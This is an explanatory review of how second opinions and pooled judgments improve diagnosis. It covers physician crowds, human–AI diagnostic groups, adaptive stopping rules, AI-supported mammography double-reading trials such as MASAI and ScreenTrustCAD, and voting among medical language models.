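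The group tended to beat its best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, but the best doctor alone did better when their accuracy varied a lot. This held for both rules, for all group sizes, and whether the best doctor was very good or only fair. Probability theory predicts the same pattern for independent experts of unequal skill, and it also appeared among these doctors, whose errors were correlated.

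*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that a majority vote of three doctors beat the best of them only when their Youden's indices differed by less than 0.17. Youden's index is the share of diseased patients a doctor identifies plus the share of healthy patients they clear, minus one. If there are as many diseased patients as healthy ones, a difference of 0.17 in the index is a difference of 8.5 percentage points in accuracy. The difference can be larger if the experts' errors are independent. When two experts are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote beats the third alone as long as the third's accuracy is below about 84.5%, which is a difference of 0.29 in Youden's index. The two limits are not strictly comparable, but correlated errors would explain why the measured one is smaller.

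The study concludes that clinics with no information about their raters' individual accuracy should combine the ratings, because a group beats the average rater even when it does not beat the best one.

A clinic that wants to rely on its best doctor must first identify that doctor, and chance makes this harder. Suppose three radiologists are all right 75% of the time. On 182 mammograms, chance alone moves each one's score by about 3 points, so the top scorer of the three will appear nearly 3 points better than he is. If researchers use the same images to pick the best doctor and to score him, they overstate his accuracy by up to that much, and the group would compare better against a doctor chosen from earlier cases. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, Kurvers and colleagues planned to study next what information a clinic needs to gauge a doctor's accuracy as quickly as possible.

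Following the most confident doctor requires no past records, but selecting a doctor this way takes as much work as a committee, because everyone has to answer before their confidence can be compared. How well the rule works also varies. In *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017) found that it was the best rule for groups of up to four medical students diagnosing emergency cases. Pooling five students' diagnoses raised accuracy by 22 percentage points. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) used the diagnoses of 260 general practitioners on nine written cases and of 30 on twelve actors playing patients. They found that the most common diagnosis was right more often than that of the most confident or the most senior doctor. Group size may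 partly explain the difference, since two people who disagree have no majority and confidence can at least break the tie.

### Diagnoses from an open list

Diagnosing a patient with chest pain is an open question with hundreds of possible answers, rather than the two available to a mammogram reader. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) studied such questions in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, using data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students solve teaching cases. They used 1,572 cases and 2,069 solvers. About a fifth of the solvers were students, and most of the rest were still in specialist training. Each solver gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

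Barnett and colleagues combined the lists by giving a solver's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and adding up the weights across the group. Suppose three solvers each put a different diagnosis first but all put a blood clot in the lung second. The clot scores 1.5 and each of the three first choices scores 1, so the group ranks the clot first although none of its members did. A solver or group counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among their top three.

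The table shows the accuracy for each group size. It also shows how much an error must cost, in multiples of the fee for one opinion, for the extra solvers to be worthwhile.

| Solvers | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Extra solvers pay if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | – | – |
| 2 | 75.0% | 12.5 points | 8 fees |
| 5 | 80.3% | 5.3 points | 57 fees |
| 9 | 85.6% | 5.3 points | 75 fees |

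The second opinion alone supplied more than half of the total gain. The scoring explains this apparent exception to the rule that a second voter cannot improve on the first. If two solvers each name one diagnosis and disagree, the combined list includes both and counts as right if either diagnosis is right. For groups of two, the measure is therefore similar to an any-correct score. It suits a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to test for, but it overstates the benefit for one who has to choose a treatment.

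Barnett and colleagues also used a stricter measure, counting only each solver's first diagnosis and only the group's top choice. Groups of nine were still 19.7 points more accurate than individuals.

Even so, the errors overlapped a lot. If nine solvers each listed the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time and their errors were independent, at least three of them would list it in 98% of cases. Wrong answers should scatter across the many possible diagnoses, so three solvers would often be enough to put the correct one in the group's top three. The real groups had it in their top three in 86% of cases, most likely because some cases misled nearly everyone.

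Groups of non-specialists also beat specialists in the specialists' own fields. On 166 cases, a single specialist was right 66.3% of the time, two non-specialists together 77.7% and nine together 85.5%. A single non-specialist was right 63.9% of the time, so routing each case to a specialist in its field instead would have gained only 2.4 points. With so few cases, the specialists' figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so their real advantage could be much larger. Routing by personal record would not have worked for many solvers in these data, because 36% of them solved only one case.

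Barnett's team decided by hand whether each solver's wording matched the correct diagnosis. When two of them scored the same test cases, their agreement was good but not perfect. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* calls this manual matching slow and prone to human disagreement, and describes software that instead maps each phrase to a standard medical term. In a test on 1,333 cases from the same platform, single diagnosticians were right 46% of the time and groups of ten 76%, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*.

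### Groups of doctors and language models

Once software can match free-text diagnoses, a language model's diagnoses can be pooled with those of physicians. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave five models 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, for which physicians had already provided 40,762 lists of diagnoses. The models, all from early 2024 or before, were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B. Each received the same case description as the physicians and had to list the five most probable diagnoses in order.

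The system multiplies the rank weights (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) by a weight for the physician or model that made the list. Each model has its own weight, learned from its accuracy on a fifth of the cases. The researchers tested the groups on the other four fifths. All physicians share one weight, because many had solved only one or a few cases.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, but a doctor and a model together were more accurate than either alone. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually improved the result a little. Kurvers and colleagues had found that a group does worse than its best member when its members differ greatly in accuracy. The learned weights probably protect against this by reducing a poor model's influence.

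Zöller and colleagues attribute the improvement to people and models making different errors. They measured this in two ways. First, they looked at how often one listed the correct diagnosis when the other had left it out:

| Who left out the correct diagnosis | How often | How often the other then listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model (range over the five) | 34–54% of cases | a single physician: 30–38% |
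| Single physician | 49% of cases | a model: 31–51% |
| Model (range over the five) | 34–54% of cases | five physicians together: 55–65% |
| Five physicians together | 22% of cases | a model: 17–32% |

These figures show that doctors can make up for many of a model's errors, but also that doctors and models tend to miss the same cases. A physician lists the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% of the cases that the best model misses. Both miss it in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's errors and a model's, for both the best model and the worst.

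The second measure is whether they put the same wrong diagnosis first. Two people who are both wrong on a yes/no question have given the same answer, but on an open question they can give different wrong answers. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. Scattered wrong answers are easy to outvote, so the hybrid groups gained from this even though people and models often failed on the same cases.

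The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they always listed five diagnoses while a physician could stop at one. The cases are also unusual because the platform's editors pick them for their teaching value, which may exclude very rare diseases and leave too few everyday complaints. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. Stronger models have since replaced all five. If the newer models miss fewer diagnoses, there are fewer for a doctor to catch, so adding a doctor may now help less.

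Pooling lists afterwards also can't show what happens when a doctor reads the model's opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial of a customised GPT system with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the system assessed each case independently, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% on average when they saw the system's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The system alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either collaborative group. Working with the system helped the clinicians, but the trial provides no evidence that the clinicians made the system more accurate.

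Zöller and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for real clinics. One doctor and a group of models would each diagnose the patient, and the clinic would ask another doctor only if they disagreed or the first doctor was unsure.

### Predicting which cases doctors will dispute

A clinic could save more time if it knew which cases needed a second opinion before any doctor had given a first opinion. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained a model to predict how much doctors would disagree about a photograph of a patient's retina. Doctors grade these photographs from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. Patients with grade 3 or higher need to see a specialist. For more than a fifth of the photographs, doctors disagreed on whether the patient did.

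One of their measures of disagreement is the chance that two grades, drawn at random from those given to an image, are different:

disagreement = 1 − Σ p²,

where p is the share of doctors who gave each grade. If three of four doctors say grade 2 and one says grade 3, it is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375.

One way to predict disagreement is to train a classifier to estimate the share of doctors who would give each grade, then put its estimates into the formula. Raghu and colleagues prove that this method overestimates disagreement when doctors know things about the patient that the image does not show. Suppose two groups of patients have identical-looking retinas but different medical histories. All doctors give the first group grade 1 and the second group grade 3, so they never disagree about a patient. The classifier can't tell the groups apart and gives each grade a probability of one half,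 so the formula predicts a disagreement of 0.5. A model trained directly on the measured disagreement correctly predicts zero.

Raghu and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a disputed image above an undisputed one, where guessing would score 50%. The direct method scored 78.1%, the plain classifier 73.4% and an improved classifier 76.6%. When they measured disagreement by the variance of the grades, which gives large differences more weight, the direct method scored 74.8% and both classifiers 70.6%.

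Disagreement is an imperfect guide, since doctors may all agree on the wrong grade. The researchers therefore also used a smaller set of images. Three doctors had graded each of these images separately, then discussed it until they agreed on a final grade. Most of the images also had more than ten individual grades, usually from specialists. The task was to predict for which images the majority of the individual grades would differ from the final one. The best direct model scored 81.0% and the best classifier 79.0%.

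They then ranked the images by how far the individual grades were from the final grade, and compared this ranking with the model's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.68 for the best direct model. A ranking from the grades of four doctors scored 0.64, and one from five doctors scored 0.68. The model was therefore as good at finding the cases that most needed attention as asking five doctors about every image.

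The gain from asking another doctor depends both on finding disputed cases and on how often an arbiter settles them correctly, and Raghu and colleagues' model does not estimate the second. An image so blurred that every doctor is guessing will rank near the top of the list, but another opinion will help very little. Some disputes are also mere slips. Raghu and colleagues cite a tuberculosis study in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. A second look by the same radiologist might have settled some of those cases.

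### Inferring a second opinion from the first

Once one doctor has answered, the system can use that answer as well as the image. In *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022), Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use the first expert's answer to infer what another expert would have said if they had received the case instead, which they treat as a counterfactual question.

The method is a form of the Gumbel-Max model. For each expert, the model adds a random number to the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives each answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. The random numbers come from a distribution that makes the model pick each answer with exactly its original probability. Only experts who resemble each other share the same random numbers, so they tend to give the same answer.

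With two possible answers, this is the same as drawing one number between 0 and 1. Suppose that Dr B has a 60% chance of calling a certain lesion melanoma and Dr C has a 50% chance. Dr B says "melanoma" if the number is below 0.6, and Dr C if it is below 0.5. If the doctors are similar and share the number, Dr B's answer reveals a lot about Dr C's:

- if Dr B says "melanoma", the number is below 0.6, so Dr C agrees with a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 83%;
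- if Dr B says "mole", the number is above 0.6, so Dr C is certain to say "mole" too.

If the doctors are not similar, Dr C's chance of saying "melanoma" is 50% whatever Dr B says.

A system could use these predictions to save fees. After Dr B has said "mole", it would be pointless to pay Dr C for an answer that the system can already predict. An accurate doctor who is less similar to Dr B can add more information, because her answer is harder to predict. Top-k deferral does not distinguish between similar and dissimilar doctors.

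A predicted opinion adds no new information about the patient, however, because the model infers Dr C's answer from Dr B's answer and from past behaviour. If Dr C would have noticed an unusual border that Dr B overlooked, only asking her would reveal it. Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that the experts form their opinions without communicating. They tested the model on only one real data set and have not yet studied whether showing doctors the inferred opinions helps.

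### When to stop collecting votes

Volunteer projects face the same decision repeatedly, because they can always ask one more person. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers classify photographs of galaxies by shape. *Galaxy Zoo*, a section of the book Bit by Bit, describes how the organisers combined 40 million classifications into a consensus for each galaxy, giving more weight to the better volunteers. The results agreed closely with three smaller sets made by professional astronomers. Volunteers are unpaid, but their effort is limited. Segal, Kamar and colleagues point out in *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science* that volunteers typically classify only a few items before they leave, so extra votes on obvious galaxies leave fewer for doubtful ones.

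Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, used Galaxy Zoo data to build a system that decides whether to ask another volunteer to classify a galaxy. Its Bayesian models update their probabilities with each new piece of evidence. Some estimate the galaxy's class from the volunteers' votes and the output of image-analysis software, and others predict how the next volunteers will vote. The system uses both to decide whether another vote would help enough to justify asking for it.

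As a simplified case, suppose that a galaxy is equally likely to be spiral or elliptical, and that each volunteer is independently right 80% of the time. Each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 4, so only the size of the lead matters. A lead of one vote gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the leading answer is right. A lead of two gives 16 to 1, or 94.1%, and a lead of three gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

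| Rule | Average votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask three | 3.00 | 89.6% |
| Stop at a lead of two | 2.94 | 94.1% |
| Stop at a lead of three | 4.85 | 98.5% |

Stopping once one answer leads by two votes takes slightly fewer votes than always collecting three, and makes little more than half as many errors, because the extra votes go to disputed galaxies. Waiting for a lead of three takes 1.9 more votes per galaxy on average, and is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than about 44 votes.

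A system that looks only one vote ahead would stop too early. After a single vote for "spiral", a second vote can at most produce a tie, so it can improve the answer only if a third follows. The system therefore needs a model of how volunteers will behave, so that it can predict whole sequences of future votes.

Software that analyses the image can also reduce the number of human votes needed. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the volunteers', its answer can count as the first vote. The system then needs an average of 1.94 human votes to reach a lead of two, with the same accuracy as before.

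The stopping rule is vulnerable to errors that volunteers share. Suppose that a spiral galaxy is so faint that 80% of volunteers see it as elliptical. A system that doesn't account for this will stop after the same 2.94 votes on average, get the wrong answer 94.1% of the time and assign it the usual 94.1% probability. Asking more volunteers would only raise the probability that the system assigns to the wrong answer. The galaxy's consensus label would very likely be wrong too, so researchers who check the system against that label would count the wrong answer as correct.

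## Trials of second readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides the best measurements of what a second expert adds, because many national programmes pay for one in every case. Under double reading, two clinicians read each mammogram separately. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests, the case goes to arbitration, where the decision is made by a third reader or at a meeting. According to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, double reading is standard practice in more than 27 European countries and in Japan and Australia. Readers in these programmes decide what happens to real patients, whereas Wolf, Kurvers and their colleagues pooled readings that had already been recorded.

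Programmes also find out later how often the readers were wrong. Biopsies show which of the recalled women have cancer, and registries record interval cancers, which appear between two screenings after the first one failed to find them. For Norway's programme, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports 3,024 cancers found at 487,118 screenings and 911 interval cancers, together about 0.8% of screenings. A reader who cleared every woman would be right about 99% of the time, so instead of overall accuracy researchers report sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers find, and specificity, the share of healthy women they clear.

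### What a second reader adds

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two people read without knowing each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer, raising cancers found by 13% and recalls by 21%. False positives, meaning recalled women without cancer, rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 screenings.

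Second readers found one extra cancer per 1,200 or so readings, with six or seven needless recalls for each, while first readers found one cancer per 160 or so readings. A second opinion on every mammogram is therefore worthwhile only if finding a cancer earlier is worth more than about 1,200 reading fees plus the harm of those recalls. The fees alone are far above the 21 in the earlier example of three independent experts, mainly because nearly all the second readings are of healthy women.

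The gain also depends on who the second reader is. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists formed 28 pairs. Double reading with a consensus discussion would have raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%, finding 37 more cancers and recalling 148 more women. The two breast specialists among the eight found 25 of those 37 cancers, so much of the benefit of a second reading came from the chance that a specialist would do it.

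Two readers find fewer extra cancers than they would if their errors were independent. Of the 3,935 cancers in the Norwegian data, both readers had passed 735 (19%) as normal. A single reader missed 28% to 30% on average, so two independent readers would both have missed only 8% or 9%. These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.5. (The miss rates are ranges because the data do not show whether one or both readers had flagged 176 of the interval cancers.) Some of the overlap was unavoidable, since some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram or have not begun to grow when it is taken.

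### How the arbitration rule changes the result

Most English centres use a group to settle disagreements between the two readers. Of the 46 centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 33 used a group of two or more who reached a consensus, and 13 used a single third reader. Some centres also sent women to arbitration when both readers wanted to recall them, to limit recalls.

The simplest alternative is to recall a woman only if both readers flag her mammogram. In Norway, 10,970 recalls came after both readers flagged the mammogram, and about one in five of these women had cancer. Another 8,810 came after the readers disagreed, and about one in thirteen of these women had cancer. Recalling women only when both readers agreed to would have cut recalls by 45% but missed 697 cancers, 23% of those found at screening.

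Recalling everyone whom either reader flags would find more cancers, because arbitration sometimes dismisses a correct suspicion. In Norway, 117 of the 911 interval cancers were in women whom a reader had flagged but who were cleared at consensus. But needless recalls would also rise sharply. Robinson and Johnston, in the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), reviewed two years of disagreements at one screening unit. The consensus meetings discussed 815 women and recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer. Recalling all 815 would have sent another 503 women for tests.

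### MASAI: one reader or two, depending on an AI score

When researchers tested an earlier generation of detection software in Britain as a replacement for one of the two readers, specificity fell and recalls rose significantly. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden used newer software and kept the second reader only for the most suspicious mammograms, an example of adaptive consultation in practice.

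Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marks suspicious areas. Readers have instructions to look at the image without the marks first.
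4. A reader can clear the woman, recall her or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. Readers should recall women with a score above 9.8 unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.

The AI sets the number of readers before anyone looks at the image, as the second model does in top-k deferral. The readers can then ask for more opinions through the consensus meeting.

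The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines results from both papers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
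|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10 and so needed two readers. The average fell from 2.07 to 1.15 readings per woman, with each consensus meeting apparently counted as two readings.

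The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% met that criterion. The result makes a large increase unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the AI prevents any interval cancers.

This small number of second readings is enough because the AI gives most cancers a high score. In a study of Norwegian mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in MASAI gave 87% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. Suppose second readers find 83 extra cancers per 100,000 women, as in the study of 99,013 mammograms, and 87% of those cancers are among the 7% of women with a score of 10. Then second readings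 for those 7,000 women would find about 72 of the cancers, or one per 100 readings, while the other 93,000 readings would find about 11, or one per 8,500. The real difference is probably smaller, since cancers that the first reader overlooks are often faint and may also get lower scores.

### What MASAI cannot separate

In MASAI, most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, but that reader also saw the AI's risk score and, for the higher scores, its marks on the image. The trial had no group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's help, and none in which the AI determined the number of readers but showed them no scores or marks. The 29% increase in cancer detection is therefore the effect of the whole procedure, and the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

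The AI's help to the readers probably caused nearly all of the increase. With one less reader to notice a cancer, the programme detects about 0.1 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, by the rough calculation above. Yet screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group than in the standard group. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers. They hoped readers would raise fewer false alarms when they knew a woman was at low risk, and miss fewer cancers when they knew she was at high risk.

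A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite comes closer to isolating this effect, because two radiologists read every examination, whether with or without AI. Among women who had ordinary mammograms, radiologists detected 8.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled 6.6% of women with AI and 6.2% without. The comparison group came from earlier records, so other differences between the periods may have contributed to these results.

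The same uncertainty affects the savings. If the AI's help accounts for the gain, two readers with AI might find more cancers than one reader with AI. MASAI's data cannot show how many more, or whether finding them would justify nearly 50,000 extra readings.

### ScreenTrustCAD: four combinations of readers on the same women

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of all 55,581 women without knowing the others' decisions. If any of them flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with access to the AI's score and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman.

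In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) compared four combinations of readers on the same women, which was possible because every woman had all three readings. For each combination, they counted only the women whom at least one of its readers had flagged.

| Initial readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found | Initial readings by radiologists |
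|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 | about 111,000 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 | about 56,000 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 | none |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 | about 111,000 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased the number of cancers found by 4% and reduced recalls by 4%. The remaining radiologist and the AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but radiologists dismissed enough of these cases in discussion that recalls still fell. For every 100,000 women screened, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five readings, the added discussions would offset less than a tenth of the time saved.

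With one radiologist added, screening found 15 more cancers than with the AI alone, about one per 3,700 initial readings, and led to 680 more needless recalls. With a second radiologist, it found another eight, about one per 6,900 initial readings, and led to 152 more needless recalls. The first radiologist's reading may well be worthwhile, but the case for the second is much weaker once the AI has read the image.

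The discussions make it harder to judge the AI by itself. The radiologists recalled 87 (5%) of the 1,898 women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Of those 87 women, 22% had cancer, compared with 15% of the women recalled after a radiologist's flag. This suggests that the radiologists required stronger evidence to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her. Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists were more inclined to dismiss these cases because they knew that two radiologists had seen nothing wrong, and that the trial therefore underestimates the AI.

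There is also reason to think the result for AI alone is too favourable. At least one radiologist had also flagged 227 of the 246 cancers in that row, which may have helped persuade those in the discussion to recall the women. If the AI were the only initial reader, they would have to judge those mammograms without a radiologist's flag.

ScreenTrustCAD's gain of 4% is much smaller than MASAI's 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest this may be because the trials used different software and because only MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's findings while reading. ScreenTrustCAD's design does not allow interval cancers to be compared between the four combinations, so the trial has no equivalent of MASAI's main result.

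The results of studies of old mammograms also depend on what happens to the AI's flags. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, an Australian study, replacing one radiologist with AI cut the total reading volume by 41.4% and lowered recalls, but it increased arbitration and slightly reduced the number of cancers found. The AI had flagged some interval cancers that the radiologists missed, but because the study used past cases, nobody could recall those women for tests, and their cancers did not count as found by the AI.

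### Missed cancers, over-detection and reliance on the AI

MASAI's interval-cancer rate is the best evidence against the concern that, without a second reader, a lone reader will miss cancers that a colleague would have caught, because missed cancers should tend to appear before the next screening. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers that were larger than 20 mm or more advanced (38, compared with 48). Detection did not improve for invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Screening found 31 of them in the AI group and 40 in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to watch that type closely.

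Finding more cancers is also not automatically a benefit, because some may be over-detected, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms and the women are treated for nothing. In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Screen-detected and interval cancers together came to about 420 with AI and 355 without, although random assignment should give both groups roughly the same number of cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never.

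They also raise the reported sensitivity, because each one counts as a correct detection. If the AI group had really contained only 355 cancers, about 82 of them interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 77% instead of 80.5%.

Hernström and colleagues reply that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. The AI group had 21 more invasive cancers of the subtypes with a poorer outlook. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel also considers the results a real benefit.

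But among invasive cancers, the lowest-grade ones increased the most, from 67 to 100, so some over-detection remains possible. The next round of screening will be a better test, because fewer advanced cancers should appear in the AI group if the AI mostly found dangerous cancers early.

Readers might also follow the AI uncritically. In MASAI they did not do so when it gave a high score: they recalled only 38.9% of the women with scores above 9.8, although they had been instructed to recall all of them except obvious false alarms. Uncritical reliance on low scores is harder to detect, because a reader who clears a "low-risk" image after a glance records the same decision as one who studied it carefully. If many readers had missed cancers this way, interval cancers should have risen, but they did not. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection improved during the trial partly because readers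 came to trust the AI more. Growing trust could also make readers less careful in later years, so programmes would need to keep counting interval cancers after the trial.

The software's settings may also not carry over to a new clinic. The manufacturer had calibrated MASAI's system to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% scored 10. The researchers in Stockholm chose a threshold that should have detected 2% more cancers, but it detected 4% more. Updates can change the number of second readings too. In the Norwegian comparison, a newer version of MASAI's software gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. Dembrower and colleagues recommend monitoring the software in use and say that clinics may have to recalibrate it repeatedly.

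If AI had been the only initial reader in ScreenTrustCAD, no radiologist would have looked at 94% of the mammograms. Dembrower and colleagues point out that this leaves open who would be medically responsible, whether the public would accept it and how radiologists would get their training.

### EDITH: a larger trial in Britain

Britain is now testing whether most mammograms need only one specialist. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced the start of recruitment for EDITH in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women expected to take part at 30 sites over three years. A specialist will still look at every image. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's leaders, as saying the team has tested four AI systems for accuracy. MASAI used a single AI system and one make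 of mammography machine in southwest Sweden, so EDITH should better show how far MASAI's results apply elsewhere.

According to dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer*, one group of women will have standard double reading and two groups will have AI-assisted reading. In the AI-assisted groups, one expert will check the mammogram if the likelihood of cancer is low, and two will check it if it is high. unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026) adds that the AI will grade the images before the experts read them in one group and check them afterwards in the other.

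Comparing the two AI groups could show whether readers do better when they see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. But if both groups follow the rule that dpa-AFX describes, EDITH, like MASAI, will not separate the effect of having fewer readers from that of the AI's help.

The researchers also want to make sure the AI does not cause needless recalls or over-detect harmless changes. According to unwire.hk, the NHS will change its procedure only if the evidence shows the new one is as safe and effective as double reading.

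The potential saving in readers' time is large. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) puts the screening programme at about 2.1 million screenings a year, each of which is read twice under double reading. Readers in England must each examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so the second readings alone would meet that minimum for about 420 readers. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, told LBC that the trial could free up radiologists' time but would not quickly fix the shortage. More than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, and their number has grown by an average of only 2% over the past five years.

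## Tests of routing and voting among language models

A second opinion from a language model takes seconds and often costs less than a cent, whereas one from a radiologist takes up scarce time. Researchers can also give every model the same thousands of questions and see exactly which mistakes the models share, so they don't have to rely on simulated experts or incomplete records. And a single model can give different answers when asked the same question several times, because models normally generate each piece of text partly at random.

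*FrugalGPT* (2023), a proposal for using language models more cheaply, divides the fee billed for each query into a charge for the length of the question, a charge for the length of the answer and sometimes a fixed charge. The exact fee is therefore known only when the answer is complete, so a router has to use averages from past queries.

### A vote of twelve models on medical questions

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models from six companies 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four medical tests. They then took the majority answer of every committee that the twelve models could form, with ties going to the most accurate member. The table gives each system's cost as a multiple of that of the best single model, Qwen 3.7 Plus.

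| System | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus alone | 88.3% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash alone | 86.8% | 0.14 |
| Vote of all twelve models | 88.0% | 10.2 |
| Vote of the best four, chosen with hindsight | 89.4% | 3.1 |
| Vote of the six smaller models | 85.1% | 2.2 |

The vote of all twelve models was no better than the best model alone, and the 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Nearly half of the vote's cost came from two medically trained models that the researchers reached through a different provider. Even without those two models' fees, the vote would have cost more than five times as much as using the best model alone.

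The committee of four gained 1.1 points for 2.1 extra fees, so it pays if an error costs more than about 190 fees. One fee was a fifth of a cent, which puts the threshold at about 37 cents, and a wrong answer about a patient costs far more. The stronger objection is that the researchers picked this committee from 495 possible committees of four after seeing which one scored best on these same questions. A hospital would have to choose its four models in advance, and it might gain less or nothing.

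Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that several models are more useful for routing and verification. A system could send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or use a second model only when the first is uncertain. They did not test either scheme. At least one of the twelve models was right on 96.5% of the questions, so a perfect router would beat the best model by about eight percentage points. But the 96.5% includes questions that a weak model got right by guessing among three or four options.

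The multiple-choice format also limits how far the voting result applies to medical practice. When the researchers withheld the options on 2,576 of the questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They did not repeat the vote in this format, where voting might help more or less. Wrong answers can scatter more widely without options, which helps a vote, but the models are also wrong much more often. Some of the questions may also have been in the training data. Given only the answer options, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions, and the models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. If many models were trained on the same test questions, they would appear more alike and more accurate than they would be on new patients.

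### How often models make the same mistake

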